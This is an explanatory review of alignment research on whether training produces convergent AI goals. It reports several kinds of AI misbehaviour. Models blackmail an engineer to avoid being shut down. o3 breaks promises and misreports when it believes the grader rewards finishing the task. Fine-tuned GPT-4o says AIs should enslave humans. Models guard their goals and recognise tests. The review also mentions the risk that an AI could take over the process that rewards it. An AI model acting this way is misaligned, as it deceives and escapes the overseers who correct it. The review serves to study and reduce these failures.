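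The researchers should train each combination more than once, to see how much models trained the same way differ by chance. They should also choose outcomes on which agents with different goals would disagree, and let the models act on their preferences as well as report them.

Even then, humans would have written both bodies of text, and nearly all humans dislike pain and love their children. Large models might become alike by learning what all human writing has in common. Agents that had learned only in simulated worlds, without human text, would avoid this problem. They might not understand a question about kayaks, so researchers would have to infer their goals from what they did.

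## Experiments that train values into AI models

Researchers can separate some effects of training from those of ability by training copies of the same model in different ways. If the copies then behave differently, the training must be responsible. If they drift towards the same goal however they are trained, that would support pragmatic inevitability, the claim that almost all feasible methods produce an agent that pursues one particular goal.

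### Copies of one model

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They trained each copy to flatter a different party: its user, OpenAI's leadership, or its grader (the automated process that scores a model's work). They then taught the copies, falsely, that these parties disagreed about how to write code. On short programming tasks, each copy consistently sided with the party it flattered.

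The copies should be about equally capable, since they are the same model apart from some extra training. At this level of ability, then, intelligence does not determine whom a model will try to please. An inevitabilist can still reply, as they can about Mengele, that the copies would agree if they were clever enough. Three aims are also far fewer than orthogonality requires.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a model choose its own aims, whereas people chose the aims in the previous experiment. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Most prompts were about the model itself, the risks of AI and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9 by any standard it chose.

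Zhong ran this experiment 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. The 60 resulting models all differed somewhat. One claimed to have human-like feelings, another expressed love for the universe, another expressed loyalty to the Party, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but the trained models identified themselves as various things, including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

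If every mind free to shape itself tended toward the same goal, we might expect some sign of it here, and there was none. This is only weak evidence against such convergence. Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project, and a model this small can hardly reason about which goals are worth having. A model's descriptions of itself are also a poor guide to its goals, especially since many of the trained versions answered yes to almost any question.

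### Training on the test and training for the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers used three such tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average.

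Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI resists the temptation helped surprisingly little. It worked much better when the AI in the examples also gave ethical reasons for resisting. In the most efficient training, users rather than the AI faced the dilemmas, and the AI gave them careful advice. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

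| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also gives ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

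Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in automated audits of other situations, although the last two rows look equally good. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on the advice carried over better, and the resulting model had the best overall score on an older version of the audit.

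The quality of the advice mattered greatly. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the model misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

They also tried changing what the model expects of AIs in general. They trained a base model, which had only learned to predict text, on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment on smaller models, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

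Kutasov and colleagues suspect that without enough safety training, a model treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and acts as AIs often do in science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to depend on playing its usual character.

These results fit implementation dependence, the claim that feasible methods can yield both AI with the intended values and AI without them. The same starting model behaved well or badly depending on the text it was then trained on. The method doesn't seem to require this particular constitution, so a developer with other values could presumably write a different one. But a model already trained on human text might adopt some constitutions more readily than others, which Kutasov and colleagues didn't set out to test. They worked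 mainly with small and medium-sized models and don't know how well the methods will work on more capable ones.

Another Anthropic researcher, Jack Lindsey, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reports a failure of this kind as well as some successes. But it makes implementation dependence harder to confirm, because a model that resists blackmail only in familiar tests may not have the values its makers intended.

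### Values that change together

Training can also change a model much more than its developers intend. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were hostile or otherwise alarming, and in some it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

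In this experiment, training a model to be dishonest about flaws in its code also made it hostile towards people, at least some of the time. If honesty and friendliness varied independently, changing one would not affect the other, and every combination of the two traits would be equally easy to produce.

However, a model can learn to write insecure code without becoming hostile. This happened in one variation, where the user said that the insecure code was for a class on computer security. Apparently the original model had learned from the deceit in its examples, not just from the bad code. In another variation, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and it was hostile only when the phrase appeared.

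OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a toxic character and strongly influenced whether the model misbehaved. Models are trained on human writing, and a person who secretly plants security holes in someone else's program is probably unpleasant in other ways, so a model that learns to write like that person may pick up the rest of the character. The researchers also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to make the model behave well again.

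Something similar happens when models learn to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence that training a model on open cheating makes it misbehave on unrelated prompts too. Researchers can partly prevent this with "inoculation prompting", which means changing the instructions during training so that they come closer to asking for the cheating.

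These experiments count against the idea that people can change one value and expect the rest to stay the same. They are much weaker evidence against weak orthogonality, because a little extra training or a different explanation was enough to separate the traits. The links between traits may also come from human writing, so an AI that learned from something else might have different links, or none that we would recognise.

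### Reward as a common goal

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to write code, prove theorems and answer politely, and in each case something has to score the results. A model trained this way could learn to value either the task or the score, which serves as its reward. If most models learned to value reward, it would be a good candidate for the one goal that pragmatic inevitability requires.

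A model whose goal is to do what its makers intend is hard to distinguish from one whose goal is a high score, because both behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the makers intend. Højmark and colleagues call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Some models show this openly. The researchers asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but left text in the prompt that seemed to come from a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. But mentioning a grader in the prompt isn't a reliable test, because models can suspect a trap. One model sided with the users because it thought the graders would reward that.

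Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by training them on invented articles, papers and textbooks, which described the grader's preferences as established facts. One test was about whether programmers should repeat an operation with a for-loop or a list comprehension, a more compact way of writing the same thing in the language Python. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership preferred loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure was

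grader gap = (share of comprehensions in the first copy's code) − (share in the second copy's code)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership instead would have a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions simply made a model more likely to use them, both copies would use them more, and the effect would largely cancel out. The researchers ran similar comparisons that replaced OpenAI's leadership with users or with an invented European law.

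They applied this to copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the strength of the trend varied by task. When the choice was between two parties other than the grader, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them changed comparatively little. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular rather than to authority in general.

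Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but its task then turned out to require that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
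| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would keep its promise in both cases. The late copy kept it 91 per cent of the time when it thought honesty would be rewarded, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions might have judged it honest. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave similar results.

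The researchers also checked that the method measured what they wanted. They used it to correctly identify which party each of the three flattering copies of gpt-oss-120b tried to please on the short tasks. They then tested a version of the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The cheating version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less, which fits Redwood's view that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

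This is more direct evidence for a common goal than the similarity between companies' finished models, because it shows a presumably unintended tendency growing during training. Signs of it appear elsewhere too. The full paper reports that early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check and adjusted their answers to suit. But thinking about a grader isn't quite the same as wanting its approval.

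The trend did not appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 for an AI safety course. Olmo 3's developers have published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. A course project can miss an effect that a larger study would find, so this doesn't refute the result for o3. If this result is right, though, developers can use reinforcement learning without making a model noticeably more reward-seeking, and nobody yet knows which differences between the two cases matter.

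Even if every model sought reward, they might not share values in any useful sense. A reward-seeking model graded on making paperclips would behave differently from one graded on improving human welfare. The two would be more alike if they cared about the score itself and became able to set it. Højmark and colleagues warn that in the extreme case a reward-seeker might try to take over the process that rewards it.

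### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The o3 results raise the question of whether reward-seeking should become more common as training expands. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Its authors also tested the framework on several kinds of training. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work in many environments, and reward-seeking is one of these. (An environment is a type of task together with the way of scoring it.)

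An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. In each environment, the model can use either a local trick, which works only there, or a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and supplying it. A trick is easy to learn, and after n attempts it succeeds with probability n / (n + 100). The general strategy is harder to learn, and after n attempts it succeeds with probability n / (n + 1,000). The model spends half its attempts on each approach.

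With only one environment, the trick and the general strategy each get 5,000 attempts. The trick ends up working 98 per cent of the time, and the general strategy only 83 per cent. Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more frequent, so the trick becomes more common than the general strategy.

Now suppose the developer spreads the same 10,000 attempts over 100 environments. There are 100 tricks to learn, and each gets only 50 attempts, so each works about 33 per cent of the time. But the model practises the general strategy in every environment, so that strategy still gets 5,000 attempts in total and works 83 per cent of the time, which is no better than before but far more often than any of the tricks.

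This assumes that practice in one environment fully carries over to the others. If none of it did, the general strategy would also have only 50 attempts to learn from in each environment, so it would work about 5 per cent of the time and the tricks would win again. Presumably some of the practice carries over, but not all of it.

*Physics of RL*, a post that describes an earlier toy model, makes a similar argument without holding computing fixed. In the toy model's basic version, training continues until the AI stops improving. Even if a developer makes reward-seeking rarer at the start, the AI can still end up seeking reward if the training is varied enough. When the starting rate and the number of training environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line. If a starting rate ten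 times lower required three times as many environments, for example, a rate 100 times lower would require nine times as many.

The post's stated assumptions are that reward-seeking gives the model some advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as the local tricks do. The post also assumes that every attempt is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task while seeking reward doesn't help the model do it when it isn't seeking reward, or vice versa. This last assumption is probably wrong, since a model that has learned to program can use that skill whatever its motive.

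A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over from one task to another and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same might be true of reading instructions carefully or sincerely wanting to help. Varied training would then favour general strategies without favouring reward-seeking over the others. Kutasov and colleagues saw variety help when they added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to exercises in refusing harmful requests. The model then improved faster on the blackmail test and the other two, even though the exercises never required the tools.

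Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find several nearby motives at least roughly as plausible, which is another difficulty for the idea of a single common goal. For example, one model might want a high score on its current task, while another might want its developers to keep using it. Both would work hard to please the grader during training, so training alone would give little reason to expect one motive over the other, even though the two models could behave very differently afterwards.

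The outcome may also depend on where a model starts. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which a model gets more practice at whatever strategy it already uses most, so it improves at that strategy and uses it even more. Two models that start with different strategies could therefore go through identical reinforcement learning and end up with different habits. This fits the finding in *Teaching Claude Why* that the benefits of training on text about good behaviour survived later training. Developers could therefore influence the result before reinforcement learning begins.

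Pragmatic inevitability is true only if reward-seeking would come to dominate from almost any starting point and under almost any feasible method. In the experiments, reward-seeking increased in one model without safety training and apparently did not in another. The theory suggests that the pressure toward it could grow as developers add more kinds of tasks, which is a good reason to keep measuring it.

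### Models that reason about keeping their goals

A model that understood its training might also try to influence what it became. In theory, an agent that judges the future by its present goal will try to keep that goal, as Gandhi does when he refuses the murder pill. Current models show some signs of similar reasoning.

In the blackmail test, one model's instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then learned that a man called Kyle was going to wipe it and was having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude Why*, the model reasoned that it couldn't serve American interests if it no longer existed, so it should use the affair to stop him. In the same position, a model trained on advice to users considered five options, including blackmail, and decided to let the company replace it, reasoning that the new leadership had a right to change its priorities.

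The goal in this test came from a few lines of instructions, so it may not have been a final goal. But the example shows that training can change how far a model will go to protect whatever goal it has. An agent with a firm final goal and a good understanding of its situation might be harder to persuade.

In October 2026, Apollo Research described the behaviour of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Without being prompted, the model occasionally reasoned about how its behaviour during training would affect the models that came after it. It seemed to be trying to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them.

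This kind of reasoning would preserve whatever differences models already had, so widespread goal-guarding would be evidence against diagonality. Goal-guarding would also make mistakes in early training harder to correct.

Goal-guarding also complicates the evidence about reward. A model might pursue reward for its own sake, or it might seek the grader's approval to keep its developers from changing some other goal. The grader gap is the same in both cases, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish between them. Models could therefore all become more reward-seeking and still have different final goals.

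They would start to behave differently once the grader could no longer affect anything they cared about. To find out in advance whether a model would do this, researchers would have to convince it that nobody was grading it, which is getting harder because models are becoming better at recognising tests. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a grader's preferred coding style and a user's, it treated the choice as a test and used the user's style.
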